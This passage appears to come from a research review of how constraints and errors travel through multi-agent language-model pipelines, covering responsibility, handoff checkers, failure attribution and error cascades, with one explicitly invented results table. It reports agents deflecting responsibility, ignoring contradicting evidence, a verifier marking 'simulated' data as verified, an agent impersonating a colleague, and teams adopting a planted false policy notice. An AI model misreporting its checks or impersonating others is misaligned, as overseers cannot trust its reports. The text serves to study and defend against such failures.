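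The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the effect of adding a safety lead is causal. But they did not assign testing, discovery or fixing, so, as they acknowledge, the shares in the mediation analysis are not causal. For example, a manager's clear plan might make its coders more likely both to test the program and to build a good one. Testing would then appear to improve the score even if the plan had produced the improvement.

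The annotator's judgments are also open to doubt, because the researchers told it each run's sensitivity and cost before it read the transcripts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) illustrates how much prior information can influence a model that judges another's work. In one example, two judges each confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but one had first received a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

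The sepsis annotator received true information, so the risk is closer to hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites evidence that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and that models' judgements can shift in a similar way. An annotator that knows a program caught most sepsis cases might read an unclear edit as an attempted fix, but interpret the same edit differently in a run that went badly. This would make the link between fixing and safety look stronger and inflate the 84%. Requiring quotations only reduces the risk, because the annotator still has to interpret them. A second annotator that isn't told the outcome would show how much the labels depend on it, although some transcripts would reveal the result anyway.

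All the models came from Anthropic, and assigning responsibility may not work the same way with other developers' models. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap between teams and single agents with GPT models. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that warning a delegating agent that it would answer for its subordinate's actions reduced harm with DeepSeek-V3.2 but increased it with GPT-5, though the tasks in that study were openly harmful requests.

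Narrow roles and missing information could also explain the gap, because they change along with responsibility when a team replaces a single agent. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, adds a third possibility, the number of calls to the model. To isolate the effect of messages, Zhu ran the earlier agents once and kept their output fixed. The last agent then received their real message, a neutral one in the same format or no message, and chose one of three actions. In teams of four, it broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none.

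In a follow-up, nearly all the violations came after a message advised the last agent to act at once. The agent broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases after that advice, and in none of the 713 cases where the message recommended checking the requirements first. In a different set of tasks, where the last agent needed information from a colleague, the real message reduced violations from 10.0% to zero. The tasks were artificial and allowed only one action, but they show that a message can make a team safer or less safe without any change in who is responsible.

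A similar design could test diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis task. Researchers would keep the manager's plan and the coders' modules fixed, then give the assembled program to the same final agent under two conditions, telling it either that it alone was responsible for patient safety or that all nine agents were. Since everything else would be identical, a difference in how often the agent tested the program would be much harder to attribute to narrow roles or missing information.

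### Which target gave way

The targets conflict, which makes the results harder to apply to a pipeline that breaks a constraint it could have kept. The budget is enough to catch only about half of the sepsis cases, so any arrangement with a higher average sensitivity must have overspent. Mythos Preview's single agents scored 59 points above its teams, so they must have been over budget on average. With a lead and a document, the teams caught at least 84% of the cases, which costs about $1,300 per patient even if every patient treated has sepsis. The remedy protected patients by going further over the cost target.

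Most people would make the same choice, but it means the experiment measures which target an arrangement sacrifices. A team that leaves patients untreated may still be meeting its budget constraint. The labels also favor treatment over the budget, because the annotator was instructed not to count budget overruns as harm. A coder that noticed the program was too expensive and tried to reduce the cost would get no credit for a fix, even though it had checked the work against a stated constraint and changed it.

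A larger budget would remove this difficulty. At $2,000 per patient, a program could treat 42 patients in 100, enough to cover all 27 with sepsis and 15 without it. If a team still fell far short of 95% sensitivity, it would have failed at an achievable task, as the agents in the financial report did when they misstated a figure that was on page 12.

The sepsis target also resembles only one of the two constraints in that example, the $100 spending limit. Sensitivity is a whole-pipeline constraint because nobody can measure it until the modules work together, so it makes sense for one agent to own it. The firm could likewise put one agent in charge of the spending limit. It is less clear that a lead would have caught the researcher's misread figure, since that would have required comparing a note with a page, which the researcher could have done alone.

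### What each explanation can claim

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is strongest on the sepsis task. Making one agent responsible improved the outcome, and most of the improvement was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing. The consulting results also support this explanation. The recommender results don't, because assigning a lead alone had almost no effect and the measured behaviours explain little of the gap.

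The effect of the safety document gives some support to the view that constraints get lost between stages. On the sepsis task, the document recovered about 63% of the single agent's advantage without changing how often teams tested the program or discovered harm. On the recommender, it recovered about 43%, considerably more than the lead did. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own modules. We would expect this if the constraint had weakened by the time it reached them, although the document may also have added emphasis or advice that the original task lacked.

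The same model did the work in both arrangements, so failure to apply a known constraint to one's own output cannot be the whole explanation for the gap. On the recommender, single agents came close to the lowest possible rate of misinformation for a full list, so the models could apply the constraint when they worked alone. This explanation fits better with the coders that saw the program miss sick patients and approved it anyway. A coder that named a colleague who should fix the problem was leaving it to someone else, but one that argued the missed cases did not matter, or said nothing about them, may have just failed to act on a constraint it knew.

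## Finding the stage at which a constraint fails

Developers usually add checkers to stop bad work, but a checker at every handoff can also show where a constraint last held and where a violation first appeared. This doesn't work for some constraints, because no single stage's output reveals that they were violated.

### Four modest bills

The $100 spending limit in the financial report applies to the whole pipeline. If each of the four agents spends $30, the run costs $120, but one agent's $30 bill is not enough to tell whether the run exceeded the limit.

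*Global Coherence* (2026) shows formally that if two states of the whole system look the same to an agent but allow different actions, the agent can't work out which actions are valid, however much it reasons. A reviewer that can't see the other agents' bills has this problem. It is allowed to spend $30 if they have spent $60, but only $10 if they have spent $90.

A running total makes the overspending visible. The checker records $30, $60, $90 and then $120, and it flags the reviewer. But the reviewer spent no more than anyone else, and any of the four agents could have kept the run within the limit by spending $10 instead of $30. If another agent had worked last, the checker would have flagged that agent instead. The flag marks the stage at which the total crossed the limit, but there may be no single stage at which the violation began.

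Separate limits for each agent would let each stage check the budget on its own, but they would also forbid some harmless spending, and more of it as the number of agents grows. If two agents share a $100 limit, the allowed spending combinations form a triangle when plotted with one agent on each axis. Separate limits of $50 each allow a square with half that area. They guarantee the total but forbid $70 + $10, while limits of $100 each would allow $60 + $60, which is over budget. With four agents, limits of $25 each allow only 4!/4^4, or about 9%, of the combinations that the shared limit allows.

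### Coherent parts and an incoherent whole

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proves a similar result for systems that combine probability estimates. In one example, four agents each estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Each probability was acceptable by itself, and no agent knew that the four sectors covered every possibility.

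Kotawala measures the size of such an error as the distance between the combined estimates, *p*, and the nearest set of estimates that obeys every rule, Π\*(*p*):

ε\* = ‖*p* − Π\*(*p*)‖.

When *m* probabilities must add up to 1, this is normally |Σ*p* − 1|/√*m*. For the four sectors it is 1.5/√4, or 0.75.

The theorem compares the set of all combinations of estimates that satisfy each agent's own rules with the subset that also satisfies the rules linking the agents, such as the rule that the sectors add up to 1. Checking each agent separately guarantees a coherent whole for every possible input if and only if the two sets are identical. In the two-agent budget with limits of $100 each, the first set (the rectangle) extends beyond the second (the triangle), so some overspending, such as $60 + $60, passes the separate checks.

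The proof assumes that each agent supplies its own estimates and that the system joins them without changing them. If every agent instead estimated every probability coherently and the system averaged their estimates, the result would also be coherent, but four agents would need four times as many estimates. The method also needs an explicit list of the linking rules. Many pipelines keep these rules in free text, and Kotawala leaves open how to recover them from it.

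The theorem shows that incoherent combinations exist, but not how often agents produce them. To measure that, Kotawala assigned related questions at random to four mid-sized models and combined their answers in 1,876 tests. The combination was incoherent in 94% of the tests where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, and in 33% of those where one question was whether two events would both happen. With four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the error in the first kind of test was 39% smaller on average but still appeared in 97.8% of them. When all the estimates came from separate runs of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the average error remained.

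In a test on 20 questions, Kotawala showed each agent the other outcomes, the other agents' estimates, and the linking rule that the probabilities add up to 1. This reduced the average error from 0.519 to 0.298, but the estimates were still not fully coherent for any question. The combined work can therefore break a constraint even when every stage has received it.

Kotawala's repair replaces the estimates with the nearest coherent set, which can still be wrong. For the four sectors, this normally means subtracting 0.375 from each probability. A program does this in about a millisecond. A language model asked to reconcile the estimates left noticeable errors in 15% of 100 tests and made the estimates worse in 7%. The comparison favours the program because it received the linking rules in a form it could use directly.

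This repair also cannot recover money that the agents have already spent. Subtracting $5 from each agent's recorded spending would only lower the recorded total to $100. The same calculation could reduce the four planned budgets before the run, but once the money is spent, the checker can only record the excess or stop further spending.

### When the whole passes and the parts do not

In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026) gave three agents a puzzle about four houses and their residents, colours, pets and drinks. One agent had only rules such as "Alice lives in the red house". Another had rules about neighbouring houses, and the third had rules that excluded possibilities, such as David living in the first house. A language model planner chose which agent to ask next. Each agent could remove a possibility from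 a shared record only if its own rules justified it.

When ordinary logic programs played the three agents, every elimination was justified, but the system stalled before solving the puzzle. Language models in the same roles found the correct solution, even though 11% of the checked steps broke the agents' own rules with one style of prompt and 19% with another. A checker at the end would have approved both solutions and missed all of these violations.

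The evidence comes from one puzzle and a few runs. The scoring also counted an elimination as a violation if the possibility was already gone, so some violations may have been harmless repetition. But the result shows why a developer has to decide whether a constraint applies to the final product or to how each stage works, since a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

### A checker that records and does not intervene

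The sourcing rule can be checked at each stage, so a checker can find the stage at which each violation occurs. In a hypothetical experiment on the financial-report pipeline, a checker with access to the annual report inspects every handoff and the final output. It records whether the sourcing rule is still present and has not been weakened, whether the next stage received the pages it needs, and whether every figure matches its source page. It also logs which pages each agent opened.

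After each stage finishes, the experimenters copy its conversation and ask in the copy whether the sourcing rule applies to this work and which agent should ensure that the work meets it. They then discard the copy so that neither the questions nor the answers enter the run.

The results below are invented. Three versions of the pipeline each ran 100 times and produced a false figure in 40 of those runs. The table shows which stage's output first contained the false figure.

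| Invented results, out of 40 failed runs | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Pipeline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and the necessary pages reached the stage | 6 | 39 | 38 |
| The stage said that the rule applied | 9 | 38 | 37 |
| The stage named itself as the agent that should ensure it | 7 | 36 | 4 |
| The stage compared the figure with its page | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In Pipeline A, the stage lacked the rule or the pages in 34 of the 40 failures, which suggests loss in transit. The experimenters would still have to check how often either was missing in the 60 clean runs. If that happened in 51 of them, the rate would be 85% in both groups, and the loss would not explain the failures.

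In pipeline B, the stage had everything it needed and accepted the check as its job, but it seldom opened the page. We would expect this if models fail to apply a known constraint to their own output.

The results for Pipeline C suggest deflection, because the stage knew the rule but almost always named another agent as responsible for it. Srinivasan and colleagues searched transcripts for such statements, but asking agents directly also covers those that never mention responsibility. An agent that names the reviewer is not deflecting if the operator gave the reviewer that job. The evidence for deflection is stronger when the answers leave nobody in charge, for example when the researcher names the reviewer and the reviewer names the researcher.

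These patterns suggest a cause but do not prove it, partly because an agent's account of who is responsible may have little to do with why it skipped the check. The experimenters could test the possible causes one at a time by restoring the missing text, showing the stage its own draft as if it came from another agent, or putting one agent in charge of the rule. If only restoring the text reduced violations in pipeline A, it would be much safer to conclude that the constraint was lost in transit.

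The checker must not alter the run, because its interventions would hide what the experiment is meant to measure. If it corrected the researcher's $500 million, nobody could tell whether the analyst, the writer or the reviewer would have caught the error. Even a reminder can change behaviour. In the inbox experiment, a single repetition of the constraint cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. Agents that know about the checker might also rely on it and check less themselves.

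Experimenters can test whether the checker is passive by running the pipeline with and without it and comparing the violation rates. Since a passive checker lets violations through, they should use test runs where violations can do no damage. They also need to know how often the checker is wrong. If it misses 20% of false figures, it will trace at least one in five to a later stage than the one that introduced them, and more if errors become harder to detect along the pipeline. False alarms make it trace errors to too early a stage.

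### Working backwards from a failed run

Operators often have only the transcript of a run that has already failed. Failure attribution is the attempt to find the responsible step from that transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task in terms of a transcript H = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), where each *h* is one agent's output, and a labelled step *e*, the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. A method reads H and predicts a step *ê*. Two scores measure its success:

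- step accuracy is the probability that *ê* = *e*;
- agent accuracy is the probability that the predicted step belongs to the right agent.

If a researcher agent acts at steps 1, 4 and 7 and makes the mistake at step 4, a method that predicts step 7 has found the right agent but the wrong step. In a pipeline where each stage acts only once, agent-level and step-level accuracy are the same.

The usual starting point is Who&When, a collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025 of 184 runs in which teams of agents failed to answer research and general-assistant questions. Human annotators labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that every team ran on GPT-4o, so the collection reflects the mistakes of a model that developers have since replaced.

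Finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces EMFA, a method that models how an error spreads through a run. EMFA had the highest step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When, but all of them had markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy. Part of this difference arises because there are more steps than agents to choose from. In the part of Who&When that uses a hand-designed team, a typical run has about 32 steps but only five agents, so a random guess is far more likely to name the right agent.

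A run can also contain several errors, and a method that looks for one decisive step will miss the others. After finding one error, a method can use the links between errors that Hou and colleagues identified to choose which others to look for. The researchers tested this on TRAIL, a set of transcripts in which annotators marked the type and location of every error. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in their main comparison. The F1 score combines the share of real errors that the model found with the share of its findings that were real errors.

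| Task and measure | Without the links | With the links |
|---|---|---|
| General-assistant tasks: error types (F1) | 33.5 | 42.1 |
| General-assistant tasks: location | 35.7% | 30.2% |
| General-assistant tasks: type and location together | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Software tasks: error types (F1) | 26.7 | 39.0 |
| Software tasks: location | 6.4% | 16.6% |
| Software tasks: type and location together | 1.4% | 2.0% |

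Knowing which errors tend to follow one another helped the model name the errors but helped it much less to locate them. An operator using this method would often learn what kind of mistake to look for but still have to search the transcript for it.

### The distance from origin to symptom

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, to study how far errors travel before they become visible. An instance of Claude read each run's full transcript and recorded where the error entered, how later steps reused it, and where the failure appeared.

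Errors passed through a median of five recorded hops between origin and symptom. In the Who&When runs, an error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another two thirds of the run. The most common origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already present when the error entered. The agents usually did not act on it. In 41 runs it was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

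These cases count against lost information between agents as a general explanation, because the contradicting evidence had reached an agent that could have used it. But the sample contains only failed runs, which excludes any run where an agent used the evidence and recovered, so the results can't show how often agents ignore such evidence overall. Wang and colleagues also didn't have a human check Claude's annotations, and many of the runs ended in wrong answers that broke no explicit constraint.

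The human labels in Who&When provide a partial comparison. The step Claude identified as the origin matched the labelled step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, it was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. In most of the runs where it came later, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different error caused the failure.

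In some of the failed runs in Who&When, no agent wrote the final answer. A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found that a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the hand-designed team's 58 runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed the final answer. Human annotators blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of these 25 runs and another agent in 21. Some of these runs might have failed anyway because of an earlier mistake, but a method that matches the annotators' labels would never identify the software as the source of the answer.

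### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

In the financial report, a reader who knows the company would probably first doubt the writer's claim that revenue rose by a quarter, but the error began in the researcher's note. Changing "a quarter" to "15%" in the draft would correct that sentence but leave the $500 million figure in the note, where any other stage could use it.

Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The wait was the visible failure, but a limit on waiting time would not have undone the renaming or sent the question to the right person.

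Several things can also go wrong in the same run. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two agents half of a puzzle each and compared their results with those of one agent that saw all of it. A language model then judged four aspects of each conversation:

- whether the agents' claims came from information they had;
- whether they asked each other for missing facts;
- whether they combined both halves before answering;
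- whether the receiving agent worked through the answer again.

In 67% of the failed runs, the agents fell short on at least two of these, and in 22% they fell short on all four, so an investigator who stops at the first problem will often miss others. Failing to combine the two halves was the best predictor of a large gap between the pair and the single agent, which suggests starting the repair there.

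In a test of prompts, the instruction that mattered most did not address the problem that best predicted failure. Instructions covering all four aspects closed 38% of the gap. Removing the instruction to combine the halves lowered this only to 36%, but removing the instruction to work through the answer again lowered it to 10%. The margins are wide, at about 14 percentage points either way, and the experiment used pairs of agents on artificial puzzles.

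The best test of a suspected cause is therefore to repair it and continue the run from that point. Hou and colleagues use this method to check whether one error leads to another, but they reuse all the tool replies, such as search results, from the original run. If a corrected figure would have led the analyst to search for something else, their test would miss the effect of the new search.

One successful rerun is also weak evidence, because a language model's output varies from run to run. If the pipeline fails in 60% of reruns from that point with the error still in place, the other 40% will succeed without a repair. Five successes in a row would then happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4^5).

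## Checking every handoff or only the final output

A checker at every handoff can stop an error before the next agent builds on it. A single checker at the end requires less checking and sees the whole result, but by then several agents may have relied on an error. The better choice depends partly on how readily agents accept what they receive and how often they correct errors without being asked.

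### How an error spreads

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists cascading errors among six main ways a single organisation's team of agents can fail. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) models such a cascade much as epidemiologists model an infection.

They follow one false claim through a team. The claim may contradict the facts or, like a misstated constraint, the agents' instructions or evidence. An agent adopts the claim when its output states or depends on it. The adoption probability *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, and the coverage *S*(*t*) is the average of these probabilities over all agents. The team has reached a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold *τ* for a set number of rounds.

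From one round to the next, the adoption probability changes as follows:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))].

The product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. *β* is the chance that one such agent passes on the claim in a round, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops a claim it had adopted. For five agents that all read one another, the best fit was *β* = 0.37. At that value, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in a round if it reads one agent that holds it, and a chance of 1 − 0.63², or about 60%, if it reads two.

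The model predicts that a claim held by few agents will spread if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*. The matrix *A* records which agent reads which, and *ρ*(*A*) is its spectral radius. For the five agents above, *ρ*(*A*) is 4, so *βρ*(*A*) is 1.48, well above the fitted *δ* of 0.025.

The condition doesn't work for pipelines. When output flows only forwards, *ρ*(*A*) is zero, so the condition can never hold, however readily the agents accept a claim. Yet coverage reached 92% in a chain of five agents. The condition describes growth through loops in which agents keep reinforcing one another, but an error can reach the end of a pipeline in a single pass. For a pipeline, it is more useful to multiply the probabilities that a claim survives each handoff. The fitted *β* for the chain was 0.92, so a claim would survive three handoffs with probability 0.92³, or 78%. That figure may not hold for false claims, because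 Xie and colleagues estimated *β* by tracking a random code word, which measures copying rather than acceptance.

They also tested a more realistic error in six popular frameworks for building agent teams by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. Every agent adopted the notice in five frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the error. A reviewer without current information would have had no basis for rejecting the notice, so the test shows only that giving an agent the role of reviewer is not enough.

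The way a false claim was presented also affected whether it reached the final output. A bare claim in an ordinary message rarely did, but the same claim presented as company policy reached it in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. In the financial report, the page reference beside the $500 million may have made the figure seem similarly authoritative.

### Detection without the power to block

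Xie and colleagues' remedy is a filter between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims the record supports and sends contradicted ones back to the sender to rewrite, along with the conflicting evidence. Its modes differ in how they treat uncertain claims. "Speed" forwards them with a warning, "balanced" verifies those from influential agents, and "strict" verifies them all.

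| Defence | Final output free of the error | Output usable and free of the error | Tokens per such output | Seconds per such output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

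Strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens as speed mode for a gain of five percentage points. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. AGrail kept the error out of most final outputs, but few of its runs produced anything usable.

In another test, the researchers let the filter detect errors but not block or return claims. Detection alone did almost nothing to stop the error. Only 3.1% of final outputs were free of it, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the runs used almost five times as many tokens.

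### Whether later stages repair errors

The self-correction experiments with planted errors suggested that models mainly overlook mistakes in their own replies. If so, the next stage should repair many of them. Barrak measured this in pipelines of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model that Barrak calls 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 elsewhere.

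| Model and role | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini, critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude, executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude, critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o, executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o, critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These repair rates appear to be shares of all answers, including the many that needed no repair, so they may be less discouraging than they look. Barrak presents them as totals over three sets of questions, but all 12 rates match whole numbers of answers from just one set, AGIEval, which has 263 questions based on standardised tests.

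On that reading, we can reconstruct the counts for the eight pipelines, which answered 2,104 AGIEval questions in total. The planners got 377 wrong. Later agents corrected 179 wrong answers and spoiled 30 correct ones, leaving 228 wrong, which exactly matches the final accuracies that Barrak reports. This is a net reduction in errors of about 40%.

Executors differed widely from the average. Assuming each planner made mistakes at its usual rate in every pipeline, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received as executor, compared with roughly 14% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-4o. But Claude often followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, whose mistakes may have been easier to fix. Three GPT-4o agents in a row reduced wrong answers from about 107 to 60, while three Gemini agents reduced them only from about 19 to 17.

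Every agent in these pipelines also received the original question, so it could work out the answer from scratch. The analyst in the financial report could not do that without the annual report. Barrak's results are an optimistic estimate of what later stages can repair when they have the evidence. Developers have since replaced all three models.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of larger models reached near-total consensus with "negligible error correction", while smaller models stayed more independent. One proposed reason is that more capable models write explanations that are more likely to persuade other agents. Agreement within a group is only indirect evidence about pipelines, but it gives no reason to expect better models to correct one another's errors automatically.

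### Errors that change form

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline almost identical to the one in the financial report. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency without seeing the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about real filings. After the first stage, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. GPT-4o, without access to the sources, judged whether the figures were plausible, and a program compared them with the correct values.

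| Output of | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program | Detected by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to the error changing form at each stage. A false cost figure becomes a false growth rate and then a sentence about rising costs, which the reviewer approves because it fits the rest of the text. The largest drop came at the analyst's stage, where a checker would have to reverse a calculation to find the original figure.

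These rates may overstate how hard the errors are to detect. Each stage's rate is based on all 346 errors, so an altered figure that the writer left out would count as undetected. In a later run without checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report, so omission could account for much of the decline. But an error can still affect the report after the figure is dropped. If the writer of the financial report mentioned only that revenue rose by a quarter, a search for $500 million would find nothing wrong.

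A stronger judge caught more errors, but not all of them. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to five models, Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%. The models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, which were often believable for a large company. A judge without the annual report would have little reason to doubt revenue of $500 million.

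### Three handoff checks against one final check

The main experiment ran the whole pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions. In the first, nobody checked the figures. In the second, a program checked them after the last stage but could not have them corrected. In the third, the same kind of program checked them at all three handoffs and flagged the ones for the next agent to replace.

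| Measure | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks greatly improved accuracy, but they also left some figures missing. Of the 266 errors they caught, the next agent removed 87 (32.7%) without supplying the correct figure. Only one intervention rejected a correct figure.

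Singh and Pawar treat the drop in quality from 4.44 with an end check to 3.93 with handoff checks as a real effect, but much of it may be chance. The end check could not change the reports, so they should have scored about the same as the unchecked reports, yet they scored 0.28 higher. The reports with handoff checks scored 0.23 below the unchecked ones, which is less than that accidental difference. The evaluator also judged internal consistency without consulting the filings, so it could not give credit for correct figures.

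### Timing and repair

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether a pipeline has one. Their experiment can't establish this, because the handoff checks came earlier than the end check and, unlike it, could trigger corrections. Xie and colleagues found that detection achieved almost nothing without the power to block, so an end check that couldn't block was bound to look ineffective.

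A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction. In the separate run on GPT-4o-mini, the program still detected 67.1% of the errors after the reviewer's stage. If a final check caught that share of the surviving errors and an agent removed them all, the survival rate would fall from 60.7% to about 20%, close to the 16.2% with handoff checks. This rough estimate combines two different runs and assumes perfect repairs, but it shows that early checks could have a much smaller advantage than the experiment found.

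The mathematical model has a separate problem. The three checkers missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, in order. Singh and Pawar multiply these rates to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

This is valid only if each later rate applies to the errors that escaped the earlier checkers. Here each rate is a share of all 346 errors, and the checkers mostly caught the same ones. The checker at the researcher's handoff caught 261 and missed 85. All three together caught 266, so the later two found only 5 of those 85, and 80 errors (23.1% of the total) escaped every check. An error that escaped the first checker therefore had a 94% chance of escaping the other two, compared with 43% in the model. Fewer than 80 errors survived in the final reports, presumably because later agents dropped some of the undetected figures.

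The paper predicts that 8% to 12% of errors would survive in a pipeline of six agents with checks, but this prediction has little support because it relies on the same multiplication.

The later checks may still have helped despite the overlap. Altered figures appeared in 70.2% of the analyst's outputs after the earliest check, compared with 92.2% without checks. After the next check, they appeared in 24.6% of the writer's outputs, compared with 65.9% without checks. The analyst apparently kept many figures despite the program's instructions to replace them, and a repeated warning may have led to their removal. Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritize checking the researcher's handoff, which they consider more valuable than the other two checks combined. They did not run a pipeline with that check alone, so they can't show how well it would have worked.

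The last checker's detection rate of 10.7% is also weak evidence that errors become almost impossible to find once they are in prose, because only 24.6% of the altered figures were left by then. In the separate run without checks, the program detected 65.0% of the errors in the writer's output.

The experiment is still good evidence that checks with access to correct values can prevent many errors from reaching the final report. It is less informative about ordinary pipelines, because the program altered every figure at the same point. A check on the researcher's notes can't catch a figure that the writer invents later. The errors were also fairly large. A newer model might follow the corrections more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

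### The case for fewer checks

Singh and Pawar's three checks added only about 0.9 seconds to a run, because the program already had the correct values. A checker that has to find a page and interpret its columns would need more time and might need its own model. Barrak's pipelines with structured handoffs cost two to three times as much as simple single-model systems. Their median response time rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest settings to 20 to 25 seconds in the heaviest. Part of that increase came from using three agents instead of one.

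More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable handoffs, independently of the others. Three checks would interrupt 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of clean runs, and ten checks would interrupt 40.1%. An interruption does little harm if the agent can quickly show that its work is correct, but it could prompt the agent to replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

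Early checks can save money by reducing rework. Suppose a pipeline has four stages that cost $20 each, and the researcher makes an error in 10% of runs. If a checker catches the error at the researcher's handoff, the operator repeats only that $20 stage. If the error is caught at the end, the operator may have to repeat all four stages for $80. In that case, the early check saves $60 in each faulty run, or $6 per run on average, so it is worth adding if it costs less than $6 per run and both checks would catch the error. The saving would be much smaller for an error that an agent can fix by editing one sentence.

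People sometimes cite evidence on central coordination to support more checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team layout. Its measure of error amplification was 17.2 for independent agents, whose outputs a program joined without comparing them; 7.8 for teams whose agents talked directly to one another; and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

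The figure of 17.2 measures extra work from poor coordination, which the researchers estimated from the text that the agents produced. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Single agents already failed on about 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have had a ratio of only 1.9.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If *n* agents make errors independently with probability *p* and any error ruins the result, the team fails [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]/*p* times as often as a single agent. That ratio can't exceed *n*, so it would be at most four for the teams in the scaling study, which had no more than four agents.

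The amplification measure also did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other features of coordination. The benefit of central coordination depended on the task. On financial analysis, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Even the least successful kind of team improved on the single agent by 57%, so central checking can explain only part of the gain. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on earlier ones, a coordinator lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. The coordinator split a simple task into unnecessary parts, and the messages used up resources that the agents needed for planning. Central coordination also added 285% overhead relative to a single agent, compared with 58% for independent agents. These results support having few handoffs more than they support checking them.

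### What each kind of constraint calls for

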